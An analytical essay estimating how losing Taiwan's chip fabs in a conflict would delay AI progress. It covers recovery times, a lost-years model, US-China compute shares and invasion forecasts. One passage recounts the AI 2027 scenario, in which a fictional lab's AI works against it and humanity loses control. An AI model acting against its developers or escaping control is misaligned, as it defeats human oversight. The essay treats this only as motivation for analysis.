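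They call the scenario improbable and say it could easily fail. The sale itself is the most likely obstacle, because Taiwan's government has to approve it and the government's National Development Fund is TSMC's largest shareholder. In 2015 a Chinese state-backed company tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms, and Taiwan's security review ended all three deals. American investors hold 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei and 68% of those traded in New York, so American courts and regulators could try to void a forced sale. Taiwan could also give its government a "golden share", which carries a veto over any change of control.

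These defenses work only while Taiwan's government wants to use them. China's pressure is meant to frighten the current government into giving in, or to bring to power one that won't use them. In a politically realistic settlement, Taiwan might transfer no shares but accept Chinese control of its foreign trade. China would then control chip exports whoever owned TSMC.

For AI, a takeover could cause the shortest outage or a very long one. China might keep selling to American companies, which would keep them dependent and strengthen those who wanted to avoid a confrontation. Or it might supply its own companies first and ration everyone else. Collins and Erickson also think Beijing could forbid TSMC to invest in its foreign plants, including those in Arizona. The United States would probably seize the Arizona plants rather than let that happen, but it could not seize the engineers and research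 in Taiwan that support them.

### Should Taiwan disable its own fabs?

In 2021 the US Army War College's quarterly published an article proposing a "scorched earth" strategy. The United States and Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, so that Beijing would lose more than it gained by invading. Hunter reports that the article became the journal's most downloaded of the following two years. A reply in the next issue objected that American partners would see the plan as a sign that Washington was ready to help destroy the industry that gave them international influence. A Taipei Times column disputed the premise because China had wanted Taiwan long before TSMC made chips.

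The column's objection is hard to answer, because a threat to destroy the fabs deters China only if it wants them, and they are not its main reason for wanting Taiwan. Yadav and Reason also doubt that Taipei would carry out the threat. Destroying the country's main industry could break morale, and it would remove one of the practical reasons for the United States to fight. Beijing could also say that it had tried to save the fabs while the "separatists" burned them. Yadav and Reason find a partial, last-minute disabling more credible than demolition, and note that fab workers might act on their own, whatever Taipei had decided.

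The best reason to disable the fabs is that a supply embargo might not last. If foreign suppliers eventually returned to a captured TSMC, damage to the fabs would keep China from making leading-edge chips for longer. But the threat to disable them is least useful in the scenario where China is most likely to get working fabs, which is the pressure without invasion that Collins and Erickson describe. With no invasion to respond to, Taiwan would have to destroy its largest source of income while the fabs were still running and its people were short of food. And if Taiwan disabled the fabs and then won a war, it would have turned an outage of months into one of years.

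Evacuating key engineers would avoid some of these problems. Yadav and Reason put TSMC's staff at about 73,000, far too many to move, but evacuating a small group with rare knowledge might be enough to stop China from using the fabs well. Those engineers could also help start up fabs elsewhere. However, Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to get them off the island, and some might never go back. Yadav and Reason consider an evacuation unlikely because it would be difficult to organize.

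### Fabs outside Taiwan in late 2026

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most important alternative because it uses the same processes as the company's fabs in Taiwan. A chip designed for TSMC's 4 nm process can be made there with little change. TSMC has raised its planned investment from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. Only one is making chips in volume.

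| TSMC plant in Arizona | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 (4 nm) | Increasing its output | Since 2024 |
| Fab 2 (3 nm) | Building finished, machines due to arrive from October 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 | Probably the second half of 2028 |
| Fab 4 | Early site work | No date |
| Fab 5 | Work began December 4, 2026 | No date |
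| First packaging plant | Work began in spring 2026 | Before 2029 |

The dates for machines come from Chen, and those for the second and fifth fabs from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a more specific date for the second fab, the third quarter of 2027. The date for the third fab assumes that it will take about as long as the second to go from the first machines to volume production.

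TSMC's Arizona fabs are still small compared with Taiwan's. TSMC said in 2022 that the first two would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. That would replace about 3% of Taiwan's capacity below 20 nm, which the OECD puts at 1.55 million wafers a month. When all the fabs announced so far are finished, Arizona will have around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

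But 3% of Taiwan's wafers could make a lot of AI chips. If the first fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, which was TSMC's original plan, and each wafer yields 50 good Blackwell dies, the fab makes a million dies a month. Each chip uses two dies, so that is enough for six million chips a year. Much of the fab's output now goes into consumer devices. It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). In an emergency, the US government could order the fab to prioritize AI chips.

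Packaging would then limit the supply of finished chips, because dies made in Arizona are still sent to Taiwan to be packaged. By April 2026, TSMC had broken ground on its own packaging plant in Phoenix (*TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, Phoenix Business Journal, 2026).

TSMC is also adding packaging capacity in Taiwan. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reported in August that two packaging plants in Chiayi, in the south, were already in mass production and that three more would follow. It calls packaging the industry's tightest bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's data, memory is scarcer at present, but a war over Taiwan would quickly make packaging the scarcer of the two.

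Other companies could take over some of the packaging. Intel has a plant in New Mexico that joins dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Engineers would have to adapt each design to this method and test the results, but that should be quicker than building a new plant.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung and Intel both sell 2 nm chips, so they have the technology to make good AI processors. Samsung makes its most advanced chips mainly in South Korea. It has also built a fab in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 Tesla ordered $16.5 billion of AI chips to be made there. Intel opened a fab in Arizona in October 2025 that uses its most advanced process, 18A, and makes Intel's own processors first. Intel is the only American company with a leading-edge foundry in the United States, according to Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC*.

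Rapidus, a company that the Japanese government and several large Japanese firms set up in 2022, is further behind. It produced its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and plans to start volume production in Hokkaido in 2027. A new company making its first product will probably need years to reach a high yield (yield is the share of chips on each wafer that work). Rapidus would add little to the world's supply before about 2029.

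None of the three could quickly take over TSMC's orders. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's. To move a design to Samsung, Nvidia would have to bid for capacity that other customers had already booked, adapt the design to Samsung's rules, order new masks (the plates that carry the circuit patterns), and then make and test the first chips. This normally takes more than a year. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* adds that wafers, packaging, memory and testing all have to be ready together, so a free production line at Samsung would not be enough.

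Preparation would save much of that time. If Nvidia and Google already had versions of their chips in production at Intel or Samsung when a war began, they could increase orders at once instead of starting a redesign. According to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*, the heads of Nvidia, Apple and AMD were shocked to hear in 2023 how soon an invasion might come, and they pressed TSMC to build abroad. Most of the new capacity they obtained still belongs to TSMC.

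War could also disrupt chip production outside Taiwan. In the CSIS invasion games, China fired long-range missiles at air bases in Japan. South Korea is even closer to the Chinese mainland. If fighting or a blockade cut it off too, chipmakers in the United States would soon run short of memory for AI chips.

### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates range from 20 months to 15 years. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

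Debates about AI forecasts often cite 20 months as the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. That figure describes a gap in technology, much of which Samsung and Intel have since closed, at least on paper. They would still lack the factories to replace TSMC's volume, so the world would need much longer than 20 months to regain its previous supply of advanced chips.

In October 2026 TSMC announced plans for another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production to start in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That schedule, at most 20 months from announcement to first output, is close to the fastest a single fab can be added, because TSMC already has suppliers, builders and thousands of engineers in the city. Anyone rebuilding after a war that wrecked the fabs would lack those advantages.

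Arizona is a better guide to how long building fabs elsewhere would take. By December 2022, TSMC had begun work on its second fab there and planned to make 3 nm chips in 2026 (TSMC 2022). *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* reported that the company delayed the date to 2028, then moved it up to 2027. That is nearly five years from the start of construction. TSMC's earlier American fab, the WaferTech plant of the 1990s, took four years to reach normal operations, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. Governments in a crisis could speed up permits and pay for night shifts, but they would be competing with one another for the same machines and engineers.

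Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection* reports an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could make new iPhones unavailable for three years. Three years is a reasonable time for rebuilding one fab if everything around it survives, but replacing all of Taiwan's fabs would take longer because the supply of EUV machines is limited. The 4 nm chips made in Arizona for Apple would reduce the shortage, but the newest iPhones use more advanced processes.

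The longest estimates both come from the 2022 ChinaTalk piece. Breckenfeld said the rest of the world would be "a decade behind, at least". He assumed that Taiwan's engineers would be out of reach and that new fabs would take a few years to build. Their staff would then have to relearn TSMC's methods to get good yields. This was a fair worry when TSMC made all its leading chips in Taiwan. Its Arizona fab now makes 4 nm chips at a profit with more than 3,500 staff, so some of the knowledge exists outside the island. The fab would still lose the support of TSMC's research center and most experienced problem-solvers, but that support probably matters more for developing new processes than for running an old one.

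The article's introduction goes further and says that world production would fall to early-2000s levels "for perhaps 15 years", and that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars. It gives no model or calculation for either number, and it assumes the loss of the whole Taiwanese chip industry, including materials suppliers.

The claimed fall in output to "early 2000s levels" seems exaggerated, on a rough check. In 2023 Taiwan accounted for 30% of a $574 billion world industry, according to Hunter. Without Taiwan, about $400 billion would have remained, twice the roughly $200 billion of world chip sales in 2000. Output would return to that level only if production everywhere else also halved and stayed there. The loss of Taiwanese materials might halve it for a while, but companies in Japan, South Korea and the United States would have strong reasons to make substitutes within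 a few years. If "early 2000s levels" refers to technology instead, the claim is wrong today, because South Korea and the United States make 2 nm chips.

Construction from 2023 to 2026 therefore rules out the 15-year estimate and weakens the ten-year one. If a war in 2027 destroyed all of Taiwan's fabs, a fair guess is that other countries would need one to three years to package AI chips in large numbers, and at least five to replace Taiwan's total output of advanced logic chips. The supply of AI chips would recover sooner because they need few wafers and their buyers can outbid almost everyone. If the fabs were only idle, the length of the war or blockade would affect supply more than anything built abroad.

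The number of chips left for AI also depends on the date of the conflict. A war in 2027 would come before Arizona had a CoWoS plant, and perhaps before it made any 3 nm chips in volume. By 2030, Arizona should have three working fabs and at least one packaging plant, if TSMC keeps to its schedule. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts this will be soon enough, citing shortages of labor and water. Taiwan will also have added capacity by then, so the world could lose more chips in a 2030 war than in a 2027 one and still have more left to build AI with.

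## How many years of AI progress would be lost?

An outage would cut off most new compute but leave existing compute in place. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Those chips could keep training and running models during an outage, so AI would keep improving, but more slowly.

The stock of AI chips would soon look small, though, because it has been growing very fast. In January 2026 it was equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at the same rate, it will reach about 38 million H100 equivalents by January 2027 and almost 600 million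 by January 2030. If an outage began in January 2027 and a tenth of the supply of new chips survived, the world would have about 48 million H100 equivalents in January 2030, a twelfth of what it would otherwise have had.

### A simple model of the delay

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a twelvefold gap equals about 2.7 years of growth. But AI also improves as researchers find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. A simple model accounts for both by assuming that the level of AI depends on "effective compute", the compute stock multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. In normal times, the logarithm of the stock rises by g each year and the logarithm of efficiency by A₀, so AI progresses by A₀ + g a year.

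During an outage, algorithms improve at a rate A, which may be lower than A₀. The stock grows only by the chips that companies can still get. A stock that grows at the rate g adds about g times its own size each year, so if a share a of that supply survives, the stock after n years is 1 + g·a·n times as large as at the start. Total progress over the outage is n·A + ln(1 + g·a·n). Dividing this by A₀ + g gives the number of normal years it is worth, and the rest of the n years are lost:

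Lost years = n − [n·A + ln(1 + g·a·n)] / (A₀ + g)

Growth of 2.5-fold a year makes g equal to 0.92. If better algorithms triple efficiency every year, A₀ is 1.1. In a three-year outage in which a tenth of the chip supply survives, algorithms would add 3.3 units of progress if researchers keep up that pace, and new chips would add 0.24. A normal year brings 2.02 units, so AI would advance by 1.75 normal years in three calendar years and lose about 1.25 years.

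The threefold figure is only an assumption, and a recent measurement is much higher. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But that fall also reflects better hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the stock of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Dividing the 13-fold fall by 1.8 leaves about sevenfold. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Thirteenfold is therefore best treated as an upper limit for algorithmic progress.

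| Yearly gains from algorithms | Years lost in a one-year outage | In a three-year outage | In a five-year outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold, and they continue | 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| Threefold, but progress halves during the outage | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Thirteenfold, and they continue | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Thirteenfold, but progress halves during the outage | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| None (only compute matters) | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

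All rows assume that a tenth of the chip supply survives. "Halves" means that the logarithm of the yearly gain halves, so a threefold gain becomes about 1.7-fold. If yearly gains stay sevenfold, a three-year outage delays AI progress by about 0.9 years.

The length of the delay depends less on how fast algorithms improved before the outage than on whether they keep improving during it. If progress halves, a three-year outage delays AI by about two years at either the threefold or the thirteenfold rate.

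The growth rate of compute is also uncertain, but the result is less sensitive to it. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, total installed compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, partly because sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Using 3.3 instead of 2.5 raises the loss in the basic case from 1.25 years to 1.4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a higher rate, four- to fivefold a year since 2010, for the compute used to train notable models. That rate would make the loss about 1.6 years. But Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, though the change isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth would have fallen to twofold a year anyway, the loss is about one year.

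### Surviving supply and worn-out chips

More than a tenth of supply could well survive. If TSMC's Arizona fab made only Blackwell dies, it could make enough for about six million chips a year. Each chip does somewhat more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, so together they would add about 40% as much compute as the world was adding when the outage began. But other countries might need one to three years to package that many chips, and the chips would need memory from South Korea. A tenth is therefore a reasonable guess for the first year or two and probably too low for the third.

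Wartime spending could raise the share of the chip supply that remains, since governments would pay almost anything for packaging plants and production lines. But having 40% of the supply instead of 10% for all three years would save only about three months of progress in the basic case, and half a year if only compute matters. Even if the supply stayed at its pre-outage level, AI would lose 0.7 years of progress, because AI companies normally get far more chips each year than the year before.

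The formula ignores the fact that chips wear out. If a tenth of the stock failed every year, failures would roughly cancel out the new chips and add about six weeks to the loss. If a fifth failed every year, they would add about three months. Owners today often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but in an outage they would have a reason to keep old chips running. OpenAI already rents most of its chips under long contracts and keeps them for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Spare parts would become a problem in a long outage, but engineers could take them from broken servers.

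A leading lab could make up for more of the shortage by taking over chips that other companies use. Epoch AI finds that the top labs don't use much of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to tasks such as recommending videos, making images and running smaller companies' models. Each doubling of a lab's share of the stock would recover about four months of lost progress, so a fourfold increase would recover about eight, more than half the loss in the basic case. Governments at war might order such transfers, or merge several labs.

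But the other users would not give up their chips easily. Demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A lab that moved its own chips from customers to research would lose revenue, and armed forces would want chips too. A lab could also lose more progress than the world as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a three-year outage with no transfers of chips would set OpenAI back by about 1.5 years.

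### Would an investment crash make the delay longer?

A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market, and AI companies need a lot of outside money. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their businesses within months. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at that pace.

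The effects of the crash and the outage would partly overlap, because a company loses little by being unable to pay for chips when there are few to buy. The crash would do more damage if it forced labs to dismiss researchers, or if it left no one willing to pay for new fabs and data centers, because then the shortage would last beyond the outage. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. That judgment is about ordinary conditions, and in a war the labs' finances would depend much more on whether governments saw AI as a military need.

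### Can algorithms improve without new chips?

Researchers test ideas for better algorithms by training models, so their progress depends partly on compute. An outage would leave them with only the chips they already have. If a steady amount of compute is enough for their experiments, algorithms could keep improving at close to the normal pace. But if each improvement takes more compute to find than the last, progress would slow further each year that their stock of chips stayed flat. The halving in the table is a guess between these possibilities. If progress fell to a fifth of its normal rate, a three-year outage would delay it by about two and a half years.

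OpenAI's recent history is a partial test. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its models still improved. GPT-4o and the later o3 predicted unseen text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback.

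This is encouraging evidence that AI can advance without bigger pretraining runs, but it is less informative about an outage, because OpenAI's total compute was growing fourfold a year at the time and reinforcement learning and experiments could use the new chips. In an outage, they would have to share a nearly fixed stock of chips.

Labs would certainly look for ways around the shortage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses limits on pretraining as a deliberate way to slow AI down. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's view, one problem with such limits is that labs would push harder on reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better training methods. A chip outage would give them the same incentives. Labs would still have those methods after the outage, which could bring a burst of progress once new chips arrived.

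### What if AI does the research?

AI could greatly change these estimates by speeding up its own development. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published measurements of how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analyzes the results for 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

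It is not clear how much of the acceleration came from AI. gw's more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research at once and then quickly moved to larger training runs. nostalgebraist makes a similar point in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) about a different measure, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have made the same advance in training later, though coding agents were by then good enough to have helped. Stewart reports that AI failed a recent Epoch AI test of whether it can automate AI research.

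Suppose AI does double the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.1 to 2.2 in the model. If existing chips are enough to keep this up, a three-year outage sets AI back only about 0.8 years. If the doubling needs new chips and the outage prevents it, the outage sets AI back about 1.9 years, because the world misses a period in which AI would have advanced unusually fast.

An outage would restrict experiments much more than labor, because existing chips could run a very large number of AI researchers. Stewart reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a leading model at once. Working nonstop, these copies would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Even 1% of the chips could run a research staff far larger than any lab has today. But these AI researchers would still have to test their ideas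 by training models, and the chips for that would be in short supply.

The acceleration also matters for the size of A₀. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. If that is right, the basic case with threefold yearly gains overstates the loss, unless the efficiency gains came from large numbers of experiments.

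### How long would the delay last?

The formula gives the loss on the day the outage ends, but later events could make it larger or smaller. If chipmakers immediately resumed their pre-outage output and expanded it 2.5-fold a year, the stock would stay about three years behind its old path, and the AI delay would settle at about 1.4 years. If they restarted at twice their old output, the delay would settle at about one year.

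To catch up completely, chipmakers would have to return to the output they would have reached without the outage. Two years after they did, the world would have 85% of the compute it would otherwise have had, because most of the stock at any time consists of recent chips. But output would have to jump to about 16 times its pre-outage level as soon as the outage ended, which is unrealistic even if Taiwan's fabs survived. Catching up would be easier if a lack of electricity or money had been about to slow growth anyway, because the path without the outage would have flattened and a delayed world could reach it within a few years.

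The delay also depends on how close an AI system was when the outage began. In the basic case, a system that was one year away at the normal pace of progress would arrive after about 1.7 years, a delay of eight months. A system that was ten years away would be delayed by about a year, or by less if chipmakers caught up in the meantime.

Transformative AI may need more chips than these numbers suggest, because companies and governments need compute to run it on a large scale. Li's estimate implies that the chips shipped through 2027 could do as much work as roughly 4 to 20% of the world's workforce, if AI were good enough to do the jobs. That might be enough to start a transformation, but going further would take many more chips. The estimates in which only compute matters are a better guide to that later stage.

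A reasonable central estimate is that a three-year outage would delay AI progress by one to two years. A higher estimate would require either a longer outage or evidence that research slows sharply without new chips. An outage of a few months would hardly change the pace of progress.

### Whose AI would be delayed?

American companies buy most of the world's AI chips, so they would lose the most new compute. Designing more of their own chips does not reduce the danger. For example, TSMC also makes Jalapeño, the first processor from OpenAI, which designed it with Broadcom, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Fabs in the United States also depend on China, which is the origin of more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).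 In a war, China would have a strong reason to stop selling these supplies.

Bogaart and colleagues report that China has received only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Part of that also depended on Taiwan, and some of it probably arrived illegally. Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia reported exports to China of only $0.6 billion. Stewart calls the pattern consistent with smuggling but not proof of it. An outage would end this trade because the chips would no longer be made.

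China's economy as a whole is also more exposed. Epoch AI's Daniel Carey estimated that $15.20 of every $1,000 spent on final goods and services in China goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. These figures cover all chips, including simple ones in cars and washing machines, so they are more useful for judging the effects on prices and factory jobs than on AI.

For AI, China's main advantage is that its own fabs would keep running unless the United States bombed them or cut off their supplies. But those fabs lack EUV machines, and China would also have to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory. Its domestic supply of AI chips would therefore be limited, though losing Taiwan would reduce China's supply less than America's.

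By a rough calculation, China would have to double its stock of compute every year to come close to the United States within three years. This assumes that the two countries' stocks match their shares of compute sold since 2022, which gives the United States 72 units and China 10. If a tenth of America's supply survives, the United States would have about 92 units after three years. China would have 34 if its stock grew by half each year, and 80 if it doubled each year. Doubling would require China to add 40 units in the third year, more than 40% of what the whole world was adding each year before the outage. That would be very difficult without EUV machines. China could narrow the gap a good deal in three years, but near-equality is unlikely unless it also gained control of TSMC's output.

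### Would the United States lose its lead?

If a country or company had a clear lead in AI and its newest system seemed dangerous, it could stop and fix the problem without being overtaken. Some people who study AI risk worry that losing Taiwan's advanced chips would leave the United States and China with nearly equal compute, so that neither would dare to stop.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows why a lead could matter. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when it finds signs that its best AI system is working against it. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and humanity loses control. In the other, it slows down, uses its lead to build a safer system and stays ahead.

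Later in 2025, a forum contributor recalculated the scenario with an invasion of Taiwan added. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent in May 2025.
- OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year until the invasion. DeepCent's grows fivefold a year throughout.
- The invasion comes in March or November 2026 and cuts the flow of new compute to American companies 12- to 18-fold.
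- Each government puts its country's AI companies together, which multiplies the leading company's compute by 2.5.
- In some versions, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's model in January 2027.

In one set of calculations, AI progress depends on the square root of compute, because *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms. OpenBrain then keeps its lead if nobody steals its model. If someone does, the lead shrinks to three months if the invasion is in March and eight months if it is in November. In another set, progress is proportional to compute, and DeepCent's total computation catches up with OpenBrain's by mid-2028 if the invasion is in March, or by late 2028 if it is in November. The contributor concludes that the safer ending becomes impossible in the March case and much less likely in the November case.

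Both invasion dates have passed without an invasion, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption matters most. DeepCent catches up because its compute keeps growing fivefold a year during a war that has cut off Taiwan. From today's shares of compute, growth at that rate would bring China level with the United States in about 16 months. It would also require China to add four times its existing compute in the first year, from fabs that lack the best machines. If China's compute grows more slowly, the United States keeps its lead in compute for years.

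Compute is also only part of a lead in AI. In the model, a sevenfold advantage in compute equals about one year of progress if both sides have equally good algorithms. The Council on Foreign Relations says that experts generally measure America's lead in months, and that it seemed to narrow after May 2026. Chinese developers evidently make up for some of their shortage of chips, and American companies accuse them of training their models on the output of American ones. Losing the compute advantage would thus shorten the American lead by about a year at most, which could be all of it.

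An outage would also slow the country that was catching up. If China were six months behind at the normal pace, and the outage slowed its progress as much as in the basic case, it would need about ten months to reach America's starting point. A lead would therefore last longer in calendar time, giving a company more time to stop and run tests. Theft would cancel this benefit, because a thief would get the stolen model at once, however few chips it could buy.

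It is more doubtful that anyone would use the extra time to make AI safer. Two countries at or near war would have strong reasons to put AI under military control and little reason to trust each other's promises to slow down. They might also attack each other's data centers, which would reduce the existing stock of chips and make the delay longer than estimates based only on the supply of new ones.

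## Would a conflict come before transformative AI?

Losing Taiwan's advanced chips in a conflict can delay transformative AI only if the conflict comes first. If China acts after AI has already transformed the economy, the conflict could still be a disaster, but it wouldn't delay AI. The order depends on how likely a conflict is each year and how soon transformative AI will arrive, and people disagree widely about both.

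### How likely is a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion?

Forecasts about Taiwan are easy to misread because they cover different events over different periods. A 10% chance of an invasion within two years and a 23% chance within five years both amount to a risk of about 5% a year. If the yearly chance stays constant, a chance P over n years corresponds to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

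On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, the 886 people who had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) by November 2025 put the chance at 10% before 2028. Betting markets have given higher chances. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a play-money market, stood at 32% in May 2026. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the price in late July implied a 13% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*.

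In late 2025, Manifold's bettors gave a 37% chance of an invasion before 2030 and a 22% chance of one by the end of 2027. At a constant yearly chance, the passing of half a year would have lowered the first figure to about 33%, so its fall to 32% doesn't mean that bettors became less worried.

Forecasts for blockades and quarantines are rarer. In November 2025, 90 Metaculus users put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035. Continuum Economics' *Taiwan*, a consultancy's forecast from June 2026, gives 5 to 10% for an invasion or full blockade in 2027 and 10 to 15% for a temporary quarantine by the Chinese coast guard. That quarantine might cover only one of Taiwan's smaller islands, which would not affect chips. The lowest estimate is from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, which in late 2025 gave a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade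 or attack the main island within six months.

| Event | Forecasters | Forecast | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 10% before 2028 | 5% |
| Full-scale invasion | Manifold bettors, May 2026 | 32% before 2030 | 10% |
| Invasion | Polymarket bettors, July 2026 | 13% by the end of 2027 | 9% |
| Full-scale blockade | Metaculus users, November 2025 | 40% before 2030 | 12% |
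| Invasion or full blockade | Continuum Economics, June 2026 | 5–10% in 2027 | 5–10% |
| Invasion, blockade or attack | RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2025 | 1% in six months | 2% |
| Temporary quarantine | Continuum Economics, June 2026 | 10–15% in 2027 | 10–15% |

The betting prices are probably too high. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 is 3%. At Polymarket's July price, they could bet against it and expect to earn about 8% a year, roughly what they might hope for from shares. Few people will tie up their money for that return, so the price stays high.

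American officials also think the near-term danger has fallen. In March 2026 the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment found that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and still preferred to gain control without force. By October, officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has set back the armed forces and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's next national election, in January 2028. Xi's 2027 target was for having the armed forces ready, not for attacking.

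The risk could be low in 2027 and higher later. Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of war low for now but expects it to rise as China's forces improve. Kapper (2026) reports in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* that some of Trump's advisers feared after his May summit with Xi that China might move against Taiwan within five years.

Surveys of experts produce more alarming numbers, but most don't measure probability. Of nearly 450 security experts surveyed for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 70% expect China to try to take Taiwan by force by 2036. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that this is up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. The 70% is not the chance of an attack, because an expert who thinks an attack is barely more likely than not counts the same as one who is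 certain of it.

Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) put the chance of a cross-strait crisis in 2026 at 50% or more. But they gave at least even odds to 28 of the 30 scenarios in the survey, and a crisis can end without any ships being stopped. Experts in China are also worried. The Taiwan Strait ranked first among the country's external security risks for 2026 in a survey by Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing.

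Surveys are more useful on what kind of conflict to expect. Lin, Hart and colleagues polled American and Taiwanese experts for a CSIS study published in January 2024. The experts thought China would most likely use a quarantine if it wanted to coerce Taiwan in the next five years. 80% thought a violent blockade was likely if China wanted immediate unification. Most doubted that a blockade alone would be enough, and a third of the Taiwanese experts worried that it would lead to an invasion.

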